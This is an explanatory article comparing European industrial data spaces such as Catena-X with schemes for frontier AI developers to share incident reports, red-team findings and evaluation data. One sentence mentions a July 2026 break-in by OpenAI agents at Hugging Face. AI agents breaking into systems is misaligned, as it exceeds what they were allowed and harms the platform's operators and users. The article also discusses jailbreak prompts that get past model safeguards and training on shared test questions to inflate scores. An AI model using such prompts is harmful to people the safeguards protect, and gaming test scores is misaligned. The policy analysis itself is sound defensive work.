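# What European industrial data spaces teach about sharing AI incident and evaluation data

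## What a data space is and what AI developers could share

In a data space, organisations exchange data directly with one another under common rules, identities and software standards, with no central store of the data. European industries began developing the idea in the mid-2010s so that companies could use one another's confidential data while each kept control of its own. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also hold confidential records that others could use. These records show how models fail, how people attack them and which dangerous tasks they can perform. Whether similar institutions could let competing developers share these records without giving away secrets depends on what the records contain and what data spaces have achieved so far.

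Suppose a developer discovers that wording a request a certain way gets its model to give instructions it should refuse, and repairs the model. Rivals' models may have the same weakness, because they are trained on much of the same text by similar methods, and the rivals may learn of it only when someone exploits it. How often models share a weakness will vary with the kind of weakness. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, that failures found by one organisation "often remain unknown to others until they recur". Their experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities. This is expert judgement rather than a count of repeated failures, which would be hard to make while the records stay private.

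AI developers would also need to share information quickly. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months because models and their uses change so fast. If two companies had to negotiate a new contract for each disclosure, much of the information would arrive too late to help.

Developers also have reasons not to report incidents. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a collective action problem in which a developer that reports its own incidents harms its reputation and cannot trust its competitors to report theirs. Public databases do little to change this. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 905 and 657 incidents in May 2024. Anyone may submit a report to either one, but reporting is voluntary and neither offers an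 incentive. Such databases are much better suited to events that users or journalists have already noticed than to a weakness known only to its developer, since publishing the weakness would also inform attackers.

### Five kinds of record

The records at issue differ in who could use them and in what they could give away.

| Record | What it contains | Who would benefit | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
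| Incident report | An account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a set boundary | Developers and users of similar systems; regulators | Customer data; evidence of legal fault |
| Near miss | An account of an event that could have become an incident | Developers with similar systems or working practices | Gaps in internal controls; unreleased products |
| Red-team finding | A weakness found by people or systems that deliberately try to make a model fail | Developers whose models share the weakness | A usable attack; the design of safeguards |
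| Evaluation result | The outcome of a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields | Developers choosing safeguards; governments | Progress on unreleased models; release plans; details of model design |
| Unpublished test set | Questions and scoring rules that its owner keeps private | Developers and evaluators who want an independent check | The answers; dangerous knowledge within the questions |

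Some of these secrets are easy to remove, such as customers' names in an incident report, which a developer can delete with little loss. The cause of the failure needs to stay, because other developers would learn almost nothing without it, but a report that includes it may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Red-team findings are even harder to share. To test its own model, a rival needs the exact text that makes another model fail, but that text is also a working attack on every model that has not yet been repaired. A developer could send a general description instead, but the recipient would then have to rediscover the attack.

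Outsiders know about an incident such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they may never learn of a near miss. The developer then loses nothing by staying silent, while reporting the near miss may give rivals information about a system still in development. Near misses are still worth reporting, because they can reveal the same faults as incidents before anyone comes to harm.

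Evaluation results can also be sensitive, though less obviously, since they are often just scores. From an unreleased model's score, rivals can learn how far its developer has got, and perhaps that a release is close. Release dates, plans and costs are examples of competitively sensitive information, meaning information that could help rivals coordinate their market behaviour. Exchanging it with rivals can raise concerns under competition law.

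Sharing an unpublished test set can make its scores unreliable. A developer that receives the questions can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score afterwards may reflect memorization more than ability. The owner could keep the questions and ask for access to the model instead, but the model is the developer's most valuable secret. One side must therefore give the other its questions or model, or both must put them in a neutral environment.

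### How a data space works

The *IDSA Rulebook* (Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues, 2026), the handbook of the International Data Spaces Association, uses the definition in the standard ISO/IEC 20151, which describes a data space as an "environment enabling trusted data sharing between participating parties", based on an agreed governance framework and agreed policies, technical protocols and semantic models (common definitions of what the data mean). A governance authority is responsible for the rules. Each data space collects its legal, business and technical rules in a rulebook that every participant must follow, according to the Data Spaces Support Centre's *Introduction*.

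Data spaces rely mainly on three pieces of technology. A connector is the software a participant uses to offer data, agree terms, and send or receive the data. A usage policy is the set of machine-readable terms that the owner attaches to a data offer, such as a permitted purpose or a deletion date. A credential is a digitally signed statement about an organisation or service that others can check.

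Developers would share a red-team finding roughly like this. Developer A describes the finding in a catalogue, which holds only the offer. Only participants with suitable credentials can see the entry, which matters because just knowing that a finding exists may be useful to an attacker. Developer B requests the finding through its connector, and the two developers' connectors compare B's credentials with A's terms. A person may also have to approve the request. If the terms match, the connectors record an agreement and the finding passes from A to B over a private channel. Neither the governance authority nor any other member receives a copy.

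Data spaces are meant to give owners data sovereignty, the ability to decide who may use their data, for what purpose and for how long. Steinbuss and colleagues split this into autonomy, the freedom to make such decisions, and agency, the ability to carry them out. Developer A in the example has decided that B must delete the finding after a month, but A may be unable to enforce this because the file is on B's computers. Enforcing terms on data after the recipient has gained access to it is called usage control, and it is much harder than deciding who gets access.

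In an exchange, a record goes from one organisation to another under a contract. A pool combines the records of many contributors or analyses them together. Exchange suits a warning that is useful on its own, while pooling suits patterns that no single contributor can see, as when eight developers have each had one near miss of the same type and attributed it to bad luck. To do the combining, Steinbuss and colleagues provide for a data trustee, a service provider that collects data from several participants, performs the calculation and distributes the results without using the data for its own ends. The wider term is trusted third party, which means a body that receives confidential data from several companies and returns only agreed results.

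A data pool can use a central database, where one operator keeps everybody's records and controls access to them, but it doesn't have to. The definition of pooling in the European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) mentions a shared environment as well as a single repository. The Commission's *A European strategy for data* (2020) had already allowed for distributed pools, in which the analytical tools go to the data. In this technique, called compute-to-data, the analyst sends a calculation to where the owner keeps the data, and only the result comes back.

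The choice affects the security of AI safety records. Gekker and colleagues advise treating any incident-sharing system as a high-value asset, because a breach could increase the risk that the system exists to reduce. A central database of attacks that work on current models would be an obvious target for theft. Direct exchange avoids that single target but leaves copies with every recipient, so security also depends on how many members there are and how careful they are.

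### From German industry to European policy

The idea began in Germany, where representatives of business, politics and research launched the Industrial Data Space initiative at the end of 2014, according to *Industrial Data Space* (Otto, Auer and colleagues, 2016). Twelve institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, formed a research consortium that worked alongside an association of users founded in 2016, according to Fraunhofer's *International Data Spaces*. The initiative set itself apart from both "data lakes", which are large central stores, and loose networks without generally applicable rules.

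Otto and colleagues also sorted data into three classes that fit the AI case fairly well. Private data belong to one enterprise, public data are open to all, and "club data" are used and jointly managed by a group of enterprises. Many red-team findings seem to suit the club class because they are too dangerous to publish but too useful to other developers to keep private. But the original examples came from value chains, and rivals have less reason to share data than a supplier and customer who already do business with each other.

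By 2020 the European Commission had taken up the idea and called for data spaces in sectors such as manufacturing, agriculture, health and mobility, because companies were not sharing enough data with each other. The Commission attributed this to weak economic incentives (including the fear of losing a competitive edge), doubts that recipients would keep to their agreements, unequal bargaining power, fear of misappropriation, and uncertainty about who may lawfully do what with data. These reasons could apply almost unchanged to frontier AI developers, except that unequal bargaining power may matter less among a few large companies.

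After more than a decade, the concept of a data space is fairly settled, but the Commission is still trying to bring about large-scale use. It invested €336 million in 14 European data spaces between 2021 and 2024, according to its *Data Union Strategy*, which names scaling up as the main remaining challenge. In January, Castellvi (2026) explained in *Standardization in data spaces* that the standard sets out the essential characteristics of a data space and leaves the choice of architecture open. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft for formal approval only on 18 May.

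### Five questions for each case

A search of one large archive of research preprints found no proposal to build a data space for AI safety records. The search did not cover the general web, so a proposal may exist elsewhere. The comparison here between industrial data spaces and the sharing of AI safety records is this reference's own. *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (2025) instead treats data spaces as environments for developing and testing AI systems that respect privacy and usage rules, and the European Commission wants them to supply data for training AI. Both use data spaces to support AI development, not to share records of AI failures.

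The nearest proposal comes from Gekker and colleagues, who suggest an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, on the model of the bodies through which banks, energy companies and hospitals warn each other of attacks. Such a centre would go beyond the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some leading AI companies already coordinate. It need not be a data space, but it would have to settle the same matters, and five questions bring them out in every case, European or AI:

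1. Who may join?
2. What leaves the owner?
3. What binds the recipient?
4. Who checks?
5. Why does anyone contribute?

Steinbuss and colleagues note that membership of a data space is technically just a credential, and that the hard part is deciding who should get one. If only the largest developers belong, smaller companies with the same weakness won't hear about it, but each additional member is another place from which details of an attack can leak.

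An owner can share the full record, an edited version, a statistic or the result of a calculation. Sharing less reduces what can be misused, but the recipient may also be able to do less with it. Once something has been shared, a contract allows the owner to sue after a breach and software may prevent certain uses beforehand, but neither can make an engineer forget what they have read about how a rival's safeguard works.

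Checking has to cover both who the members are and what they do with the data. It can also produce sensitive information. Steinbuss and colleagues warn that a central observer of all sharing contracts would hold valuable knowledge about the participants. Because there are few frontier developers, anyone who saw a log showing that one of them had sent an urgent file to all the others could infer a good deal without opening the file.

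Giving developers a reason to contribute may be the hardest part. The European Commission expected contributors to a data pool to receive other members' data, analytical results, services such as predictive maintenance, or licence fees. A developer already knows about its own failures, so it gains only from what others disclose. If it considers only its own interest, it does best to read others' reports without sharing its own. Gekker and colleagues mention membership fees, contribution norms and reporting duties tied to the benefits of membership as ways to prevent this. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* recommends anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party until regulation requires more. But anonymity would offer little protection if only four or five companies could have written the report.

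Gaia-X, a European association that develops rules and software for establishing trust in data spaces, uses a similar set of questions to distinguish digital ecosystems: who takes part, what goal they share, who organises them and what they do digitally. It sets aside a fifth question, how participants recover their costs. These questions give less prominence to what binds a recipient and who checks compliance, which matter more when participants are rivals. But Gaia-X's architecture document also states that the more concrete the shared goal, the stronger the ecosystem, and any AI scheme should take this seriously. The document's example of a weak goal is "just sharing data" in some industry. Simply sharing AI safety data would be another. If the goal were to warn every member within days when an attack has defeated two members' safeguards, a company would at least know what it was joining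 for.

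## Catena-X: how the car industry governs data exchange

Carmakers and suppliers use Catena-X, the car industry's data space, for concrete purposes such as tracing faulty parts and passing on the carbon figures that customers and laws require. It is one of the few data spaces in regular operation, so it offers unusually good evidence of how shared rules work in practice. But some of its rules work only because the companies do business with each other. Most of its data pass between customers and suppliers, whereas AI developers are rivals.

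### Who sets the rules and who runs the services

Catena-X's founders included BMW, Deutsche Telekom, Bosch, SAP, Siemens and the parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen, according to Bergmann's *The alliance for secure and cross-company data exchange in the automotive industry*. *Balance is Key*, a 2026 case study by Liebert, Oswald and Hess based on 18 interviews, is the fullest independent account of what they built. The founding consortium developed the first technical framework with funding from the German economics ministry, and in 2021 it set up a non-profit association to govern the network. The publicly funded project ran from August 2021 to September 2024, according to *CATENA-X*, Siemens' final report on its part in the project. A second consortium is now working to get the standards more widely used, with the association as an outside partner.

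Catena-X divides its work among three groups, according to the *Why* chapter of its operating model. The association publishes the standards, runs the certification scheme and sets the rules of the data space. Programmers in Tractus-X, an open-source project under the Eclipse Foundation, write reference software that any company may build on. Commercial companies run the services, including the one that gives each participant its digital identity.

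The association spread these roles to stop any one company from dominating. "The different roles check each other," one of its managers told Liebert and colleagues. But in 2024 a single company, Cofinity-X, still provided all the core services. Its mandate runs through 2028, and its ten shareholders include Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems. One of the association's project managers described a technical dependency "that we cannot resolve" on a company not named in the study. Eight of the study's 18 interviewees worked for the association's management. The others provided services, software, research or legal advice, and none spoke as an ordinary user of the network.

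The association chooses its core operators by public tender and a majority vote of its board, and it can withdraw an operator's licence for unfair behaviour. A body for frontier AI developers would need similar powers, and perhaps need them more, because its few members could hardly support several competing operators. Its single operator would have to be independent of every developer.

### Joining and staying certified

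A company joins the association to help write the data space's rules, and registers separately to exchange data. To register, it fills in a form and accepts the terms and conditions. Cofinity-X then checks that the company is legitimate and issues it a business partner number and the credentials it needs for exchanges.

Admission also depends on a company's location. Catena-X's *How*, the governance chapter of the operating model, describes a list of countries from which operators may admit companies. For countries still under review, the association must approve each company individually after a due diligence check. An AI scheme would also need to assess how well an applicant secures its own computers, because a leaked red-team finding could help an attacker.

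Certification covers the software and services through which companies exchange data. Conformity assessment bodies, which the association also appoints by tender, test each product against the standards for its role. Any product that passes data to other Catena-X users needs a certificate. Systems that a company uses only internally are mostly exempt, unless a data chain across several suppliers depends on them. Advisers who help companies join can train for a separate qualification, which lasts 12 months.

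Certificates also expire. The association publishes its standards in named releases, such as Jupiter, Saturn and Titan, and each certificate belongs to one release. When the association retires that release, a company without a newer certificate loses its status and its place in the data space. These updates keep members' software compatible and let the data space cover new kinds of data. Titan, for example, added a standard for listing the software components in a car. The format for AI safety records would also need frequent updates, since a form designed for chatbot failures may have no place to record what hundreds of cooperating agents did. But every new release means more work for members, and small ones have the least capacity for it.

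A certificate shows that a product follows the standards. The association expressly gives no warranty for the quality of a certified company's work, and a recipient cannot tell from certification whether a particular carbon figure or defect report is true.

### Common terms and weak sanctions

Every participant must accept Catena-X's *Data Exchange Governance* (2025), a short set of common terms. Its most important restriction is the one-up/one-down rule, which allows companies to exchange data only with their direct customers and suppliers. Companies can agree exceptions if each has assessed whether the particular exchange is lawful. Rivals could therefore use the same contracts, but they would need such an exception, so their exchanges would be less routine than most.

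The provider states what the recipient may use the data for, choosing purposes from a standard list or adding its own. It supplies the data "as is", with no promise that they are complete or correct unless the parties agree otherwise. German law applies, and disputes normally go to the court where the provider has its registered office. If a company leaves Catena-X, its existing contracts continue. The parties settle other matters themselves, including how long the recipient may use the data and who is liable for what.

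These terms remove much of the delay in agreeing to exchange data. Two companies that have never exchanged data can start from a common contract, add a few conditions and let their connectors conclude the agreement. A separate contract cannot cancel the common rules, though the parties may vary some of them through the connectors. AI developers could adopt most of this arrangement. The "as is" clause would be especially useful for urgent warnings, because a developer that had to guarantee its account of a new attack would wait until it had finished investigating.

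Unless the parties agree otherwise, a company that receives data through Catena-X may pass it to other companies in its group if the agreed purpose requires it. This is practical for a carmaker with a dozen subsidiaries. But under the same clause, an AI developer that belongs to a large technology group could send a rival's red-team finding to colleagues in its cloud or advertising business, as long as it could connect this to the agreed purpose. Terms for AI safety records should probably prohibit sharing within a group by default and name the teams that may read a finding.

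A company that breaks the rules can lose its certificates or its access to the data space. The association checks certificates and runs a confidential mailbox where participants can report violations. The process for handling these reports was "still being worked out" in the operating model for the Saturn release, which preceded Titan. The association also said it would refine the consequences of violations later.

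The active checks cover certificates but not what recipients do with the data. A provider that suspects misuse can complain or sue, but it can also raise the matter directly with the recipient, a company it deals with every week. A carmaker can place its next order elsewhere, and a supplier of a scarce part also has some bargaining power. Catena-X may manage with unfinished sanctions because its members already have commercial reasons not to misuse data. Rival AI developers couldn't rely on such trading relationships, so they would have to write sanctions into their scheme from the start.

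### One carbon figure through four companies

A product carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas that companies emit in making a product, measured in kilograms of carbon dioxide. Suppose an aluminium producer sells metal to a casting firm, which makes the housing for an electronic control unit. The control unit's maker adds electronics from another supplier and sells the finished unit to a carmaker.

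| Company | Footprint of what it buys | Its own emissions | Figure it sends to its customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium producer | 2 kg | 14 kg | 16 kg |
| Casting firm | 16 kg | 3 kg | 19 kg |
| Control-unit maker | 19 kg (housing) and 25 kg (electronics) | 1 kg | 45 kg |

The carmaker receives the figure of 45 kg and knows who sent it, but not who cast the housing or where the metal came from. If the aluminium producer switches to cleaner electricity and cuts its own emissions to 8 kg, every later figure in the chain falls by 6 kg. The carmaker then sees 39 kg, without learning which company made the reduction.

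Suppose instead that the casting firm cannot get a figure from the aluminium producer and uses an industry average of 24 kg. The carmaker then sees 53 kg, which does not reflect the producer's investment in cleaner electricity. This is the main argument for collecting measured data. In a case promoted by the association, Ford, its supplier Flex and the chip maker Micron exchanged measured figures, and the footprints came out 46% lower than with industry averages. The measured figures improved the estimate, but this does not mean that anyone's emissions fell by 46%.

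Suppliers have good reasons to want the one-up/one-down rule. A carmaker that knew the casting firm could try to buy from it directly. Carbon figures can also reveal a company's finances. In The Asia Business Daily's *Data Platform Needed to Respond to Global Automotive Supply Chain Regulations*, an adviser at a Korean law firm's research institute argued that someone who knew a company's emissions in advance might estimate its carbon liabilities and even predict its operating profits. The rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A control-unit maker that knows how much energy casting normally takes can subtract the emissions from that energy from the 19 kg and estimate the metal's footprint. Rivals could draw similar inferences from an AI evaluation score.

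A Korean pilot has passed real carbon data along such a chain. Cofinity-X (2026) reported in July that the carmaker KG Mobility, LG Electronics and their suppliers had exchanged carbon data for a component of the Musso vehicle, starting from raw materials made by LG Chem. The association's managing director called the inclusion of suppliers down to the fourth tier "a real breakthrough". The companies used a test environment, so the pilot showed that the method works across several tiers, but not whether suppliers would keep using it in everyday business. The companies could keep their data from one another, but they had to trust one software provider, Glassdome, to collect the measurements and to calculate and verify the figures.

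AI products also have supply chains. A hospital may buy an assistant from a software company that built it on a frontier developer's model. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, the hospital knows which company supplied it but may not know whose model it uses. The hospital could send a report to the software company, which would pass it on to the developer, with patient details removed at the first step. The developer would learn about the failure but not which hospital had it. The one-up/one-down rule would need little change to work this way.

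### Finding defects early

The use of Catena-X most similar to sharing AI incident data is quality management. Carmakers and suppliers each hold part of the evidence about a defect. Suppose sensors begin to fail in cars after about a year. The carmaker knows which cars have the problem, how far they have driven and what the workshops found. The sensor maker knows when it made each sensor, on which machine and from which batch of material. If the two companies match their records by serial number, they may find that nearly all the failed sensors came from one machine in one week. The carmaker can then recall a few thousand cars instead of every car with that type of sensor.

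This is still an exchange between direct partners, but it gives them the benefit of a small data pool. The association considers this use important enough to have an expert group on data-driven quality. The website for new participants lays out a recommended path that begins with exchanging certificates and places analysing the causes of defects near the advanced end.

Catena-X's *Get Involved* reports that companies that exchanged quality data detected errors four months earlier on average, and that a new supplier could start exchanging data in five weeks instead of several months. It also says that companies can narrow down suspicious cases considerably and that savings in the low single-digit millions are "possible". These are the association's own claims, from a success story meant to attract participants, so they are better evidence of what a well-prepared group can achieve than of what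 most companies should expect.

The closest equivalent for AI would again be an exchange between a customer and a supplier. A bank that uses a model sees what went wrong and who was affected, while the developer knows which version was running and what changed in the last update. By combining their records, they could trace a failure to one update, much as the carmaker and the sensor maker found the machine.

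Catena-X is a weaker model for sharing between rival AI developers. Two carmakers that buy the same sensor can check the same serial numbers, but two AI models that fail in the same way have no common numbered part to check. Developers would first need a common way to describe failures, detailed enough for one to recognise its own problem in another's report. They would also have less reason to look for shared problems. A carmaker and its sensor supplier both lose money while a defect goes unexplained, whereas a developer may gain customers while its rival struggles with a fault.

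One way around this may be to rely on shared suppliers. A supplier that sells to several carmakers can receive failure data from all of them and, if their terms allow, notice a pattern that no single carmaker could see, without showing any carmaker another's records. AI developers also share suppliers, such as outside evaluators and monitoring software companies. Such a supplier could act as a trusted third party for failures that involve its own product, and it would have a commercial reason to do so.

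### Members, companies and working exchanges

Catena-X has grown, but figures for its size measure different things. The association had 104 members at an early stage, and a manager interviewed in 2024 put the number at 180. Members pay to take part in governance and include software companies and research institutes as well as carmakers and suppliers.

The data space is larger than the association. In 2026, five years after its founding, the association announced that the network had grown more than fivefold to over 1,000 companies. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems fast-tracks Catena-X supplier onboarding* reports that eight of the ten largest suppliers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have registered with Cofinity-X. But a company can register long before it exchanges any data.

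The number of working exchanges would be the best measure of success, but it is also the measure with the least public evidence. In 2024 the association said that companies had exchanged a six-figure number of digital twins, which are digital records of individual parts or products. Since a single car contains thousands of parts, a few active companies could produce such a number. In *Five Years of Catena-X*, a 2026 interview from the consultancy MHP, one of the firm's senior managers said that the task now was to turn successful pilots into a critical mass of productive uses. His view that Catena-X has not yet reached critical mass is more credible because MHP sells access to it and has reason to present it favourably.

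Small suppliers are the main obstacle to reaching that goal. Catena-X quotes a modest yearly fee of €1,500 for a company with revenue below €100 million and €10,500 for one above €5 billion. The fee covers exchanges with up to 20 partners, but a connector and other software cost extra. New participants can rent an application that includes a connector, and Catena-X advises on its website against running one's own without in-house experts.

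Producing the data can cost far more than sending them. The association says the supplier WITTE Automotive saved over €10,000 per carbon calculation by using software instead of outside experts, which suggests what a small company might pay without such software. LG (2026) wrote in June that many lower-tier suppliers still lack the systems, experience or internal standards to manage carbon data for individual products. In 2025, a Hyundai researcher told a Korean panel that even large first-tier suppliers were struggling to calculate their emissions.

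Public money now covers part of the cost. The Data Space Accelerator, a €23 million programme with European and German government support, pays a company €15,000 for starting its first productive use in 2026 and €30,000 in total if it adds a second. Companies are paid only after a verified exchange of data. The first payment is ten times the lowest yearly fee. Governments still offer this much five years after Catena-X was founded, which suggests that many small suppliers do not yet see enough benefit for themselves.

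Frontier developers are large, so a fee of this size would not deter them, but they would still have to produce the data. Writing up a near miss so that another company can use it takes the time of the engineers who understand it, who are usually busy fixing it. A scheme that also admitted small AI companies would face the same difficulty as Catena-X, and paying for verified contributions instead of membership seems worth copying.

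### Why companies take part, and why rivals might not

Large buyers can require their suppliers to connect to Catena-X. BMW and Ford now do, according to Deutsche Telekom, whose subsidiary T-Systems part-owns the operator and sells connection services. According to the website for new participants, carmakers require participation for future tenders. MHP's manager was milder, saying that companies that stay out will not lose their place in supply chains overnight but will spend more effort answering each customer separately. Either way, a supplier has to weigh the cost of joining against its relationship with a customer it needs.

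A common standard also saves suppliers some work. A company that sends quality certificates to several carmakers can prepare the data once instead of uploading it to several portals in several formats. The association says BMW's switch to a common format made exchanging certificates 95% faster.

Product laws add pressure to share data, even on the carmakers. From February 2027, the European Union will require a battery passport, with carbon and supply-chain data, for electric vehicle batteries. A carmaker that cannot get these data from its suppliers cannot sell the car in the EU. Catena-X is one way to deliver the data.

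The same law is the reason for the link to China. A Chinese company that wants to send certain industrial data abroad may have to apply to the country's internet regulator, which can take up to five months with no guarantee of approval. In *World's first automotive data route between Europe and China established* (Larkin, 2026), Catena-X announced in July that a Chinese company, Zhonglian, would become its second operator, with operations due to start in mid-November. Zhonglian is to run the services inside China and deal with the authorities there, while Catena-X and two industry associations lead on strategy, standards and governance. Catena-X says a pilot has shown that the exchange works. If it also works at scale, AI developers in different countries could consider a similar division, with common report formats and a separate operator under each country's law. But working attacks on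 AI models are far more sensitive than battery data, and governments might refuse to let them cross the border at all.

Rival AI developers have no comparable leverage over one another. A developer that keeps its red-team findings to itself loses no orders from competitors, except in the rare case where a competitor rents computing power from it. A big customer, such as a government or a bank, could demand incident reports as a condition of purchase, but those reports would reach other developers only if the contract allowed the customer to pass them on or a law required it.

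Catena-X shows that competitors can write data-sharing rules together. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Renault, Volkswagen and Volvo belong to the same association and have agreed on data formats, identities and contract terms, though by default none of them sees another's supplier data. AI developers could likewise agree on a standard incident report and a standard contract, even before they settle who should receive which reports.

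Catena-X has yet to work out how companies should exchange data beyond their direct partners. Laws on forced labour, deforestation and batteries increasingly require companies to know what happens several tiers down their supply chains, but the one-up/one-down rule was designed to conceal this. Catena-X's October 2026 announcement, *New Working Group "N-Tier Data & Supply Chain Network Transparency"*, invited experts to find ways of opening up parts of the chain without exposing business secrets or creating a central store of data. The group is to consider both decentralised designs and a trusted third party, along with antitrust and liability. It also has to ensure that companies see only the data they need to know, rather than gaining a general "right-to-see".

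This is close to the problem AI developers face, because every exchange they have with another developer goes beyond a direct business relationship. Carmakers took five years to reach this question because they first had so much data to exchange with their customers and suppliers. AI developers who want to warn their rivals would have to start with it. The working group plans to have 10 to 15 members, each giving about ten hours a week, and applications closed on 27 October.

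## Connectors and usage policies: what software can and cannot enforce

Rival AI developers lack the trading relationships that discourage carmakers and suppliers from misusing each other's data, so they would depend more on what the software can enforce. Connectors are good at controlling who gets data and recording what the recipient agreed to, but they can do much less once the data have arrived.

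### One transfer, step by step

Connectors made by different companies can work together because they exchange the same messages. The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) defines these messages for publishing data, negotiating agreements and gaining access. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) managed the protocol through version 2024-1, and then the Eclipse group took over. Version 2025-1 is a stable release.

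The Eclipse connector is an open-source implementation of the protocol, and Catena-X's reference connector is a version of it. The Eclipse connector has a control plane that coordinates the exchange and a data plane that moves the data, as IDSA's *Transfer Process* explains.

Suppose developer A has 400 prompts that get past its own model's safeguards, and developer B wants to try them on B's model. A registers the prompts as an asset, which is a description with a pointer to the stored file. When B asks for A's catalogue, it also gives A's connector access to B's credentials. The connector then generates a catalogue for B containing only the offers whose rules B meets, according to *Control Plane* in the Eclipse EDC connector's documentation.

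B requests the offer, and A can agree or propose different terms. The exchange can be spread over time, so someone at A could take a day to decide. Either side can end the negotiation at any point without giving a reason, according to IDSA's *Contract Negotiation*. If they agree, A sends the complete agreement, B confirms it and A declares it final. B can ask for the file only after that, and either collects it from an address A opens or receives it in storage B controls.

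Both connectors save each step in a database, and a step counts only once the other side has acknowledged it. A and B therefore have matching records of what they agreed and when the transfer happened. IDSA's reference design adds a clearing house, a service that logs negotiations and transfers, but a few rivals might prefer not to have a central record. Neither the connectors' records nor the clearing house's log shows who at B opened the file.

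A provider can write the terms before it has anything to share. The Eclipse connector lets the provider attach a policy to a category of asset, such as "red-team findings", and applies that policy to anything added to the category later. If a recipient has already agreed to a continuing feed of findings, the provider can send new ones without negotiating again.

### What a policy can express

Most European data spaces use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) for their policies. ODRL began as a way to express licences. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) describes an AI agent that operates an Eclipse connector from plain-language requests, and calls ODRL the de facto standard. An ODRL rule permits, prohibits or requires an action. It can also have constraints, each made up of a property, a comparison and a value, such as "headquarters location", "equals" and "EU".

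ODRL specifies how to write a usage policy but leaves much of the policy's meaning open. *A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* (Dam, Klausner and colleagues, 2023) points out that ODRL lacks guidance on conditions such as time, location and quantity. Two connectors could therefore interpret the same clause differently unless the data space defines the terms.

Under Catena-X's standard *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange*, each offer consists of one dataset, one access policy and one usage policy. The access policy determines who can see the offer, and the recipient never sees the policy itself. The usage policy contains the terms, which become part of the agreement.

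Every Catena-X usage policy must include a purpose and acceptance of the network's common terms. The optional constraints resemble ordinary contract clauses and cover how long the recipient may use the data, whether its affiliates may use them, how it must treat confidential information and what it must do with the data afterwards. Companies can also cite a separate contract by number, but they may not create new types of constraint.

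The connector checks only a few of these constraints against evidence. It uses credentials to check that a company is a member, that it is the business partner named in the policy, and that it has accepted the common terms. For everything else, the standard recommends checking only that the clause has the right form. A clause can pass that check and still make no sense. For example, the sample offer in the survey by Dam and colleagues expires on 24 December 2022, the day before it takes effect.

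A stated purpose can also be false. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X* explains that the recipient only has to consent to the purpose for the negotiation to succeed. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And Contract Definition* says that usage policies currently "aren't technically enforced" and rest on legal agreements. The applications that process the data are supposed to respect the purpose, but the provider's connector cannot detect whether they do.

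### A policy for 400 dangerous prompts

In plain words, A's policy for the prompts might read:

1. The recipient must hold a current credential as a vetted frontier developer.
2. It may use the prompts only to test and improve the safeguards of its own models.
3. It must delete every copy within 180 days of this agreement.
4. It must not pass the prompts to anyone else, including other companies in its group.

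| Clause | What software checks before the transfer | What software can enforce afterwards | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted developers only | B's credential | A can refuse further requests | Nothing at the time of transfer, if the vetting was sound |
| Safeguards only | B's consent to the purpose | Nothing | The whole clause |
| Deletion after 180 days | B's consent to the time limit | A can close access to its own system | Deletion of B's copies |
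| No onward sharing | B's consent to the restriction | Nothing | The whole clause |

The first clause is the strongest, but it works only if A sets up its connector correctly. The Eclipse connector needs code for each type of rule, and an engineer has to assign the rule to the stages at which that code should run, such as negotiation. Eclipse EDC's *Policy Engine* explains that the connector ignores a rule at any stage to which nobody has assigned it. If A published an offer that requires vetting but forgot this step, it could send the prompts to an unvetted company. Before offering anything dangerous, A should try to obtain it from an account without the credential.

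B might also lose its vetted status during a continuing feed. The connector includes a policy monitor, which runs on the provider's side and ends a transfer if the agreed terms no longer hold. The documentation is inconsistent about what the monitor can check. *Control Plane* describes it as a way to recheck credentials periodically, but Eclipse EDC's *Policy Monitor*, which is more detailed, explains that the monitor has access only to the agreement and the time, so it cannot evaluate rules that involve credentials. A should assume that it would have to end the feed by hand.

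AI developers could not take this clause directly from Catena-X's standard, which has no constraint for a vetted AI developer. If the scheme had only six or eight members, A could list the companies allowed to see the offer. A larger scheme would need its own credential and vocabulary.

The second clause depends on why someone uses the prompts, which software can rarely detect. An engineer testing a safeguard and an engineer attacking a competitor's product may send the same text to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, which also restricts what its members may do with shared information, faces the same problem.

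For the third clause, the Eclipse connector can express a time limit as the agreement date plus 180 days. After that, A's connector can block new downloads and the monitor can end an open feed. But if B has already downloaded the whole file, the monitor has no transfer left to end. B still has to delete the file from its own computers, along with backups, test logs and any messages that engineers pasted a prompt into.

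Under CX-0152, A can write part of the fourth clause into the policy as a ban on use by B's affiliates, but this only makes B's promise more precise.

A can limit how much data it exposes by offering a feed instead of a file. Suppose B's test system requests 20 prompts at a time, and A learns after the third batch that B's systems are not secure. A can then stop the feed, so B has 60 prompts instead of 400, though A still has no control over those 60.

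### Control at the recipient's end

Enforcing the other clauses would require software on B's computers that A can trust. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) sets out a general theoretical model for such software. Traditional access control makes one decision, before granting access. The model extends this by letting the software keep checking while someone uses the data and withdraw permission partway through.

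The software bases its decisions on three kinds of check. Authorizations concern the attributes of the user and the data, such as whether an engineer belongs to B's safety team. Obligations are what the user must do before or during use, such as agreeing to have each test logged. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Using the data can also change the attributes. If an engineer has an allowance of 50 tests, each test reduces it by one, and the software refuses the fifty-first.

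B's duty to delete the prompts later does not fit this model easily. Park and Sandhu's obligations apply before or during a particular use, and their core models leave out standing duties that affect only future requests. Park and Sandhu also point out that controlling data on the user's computer requires a trusted monitor there, but they do not design one.

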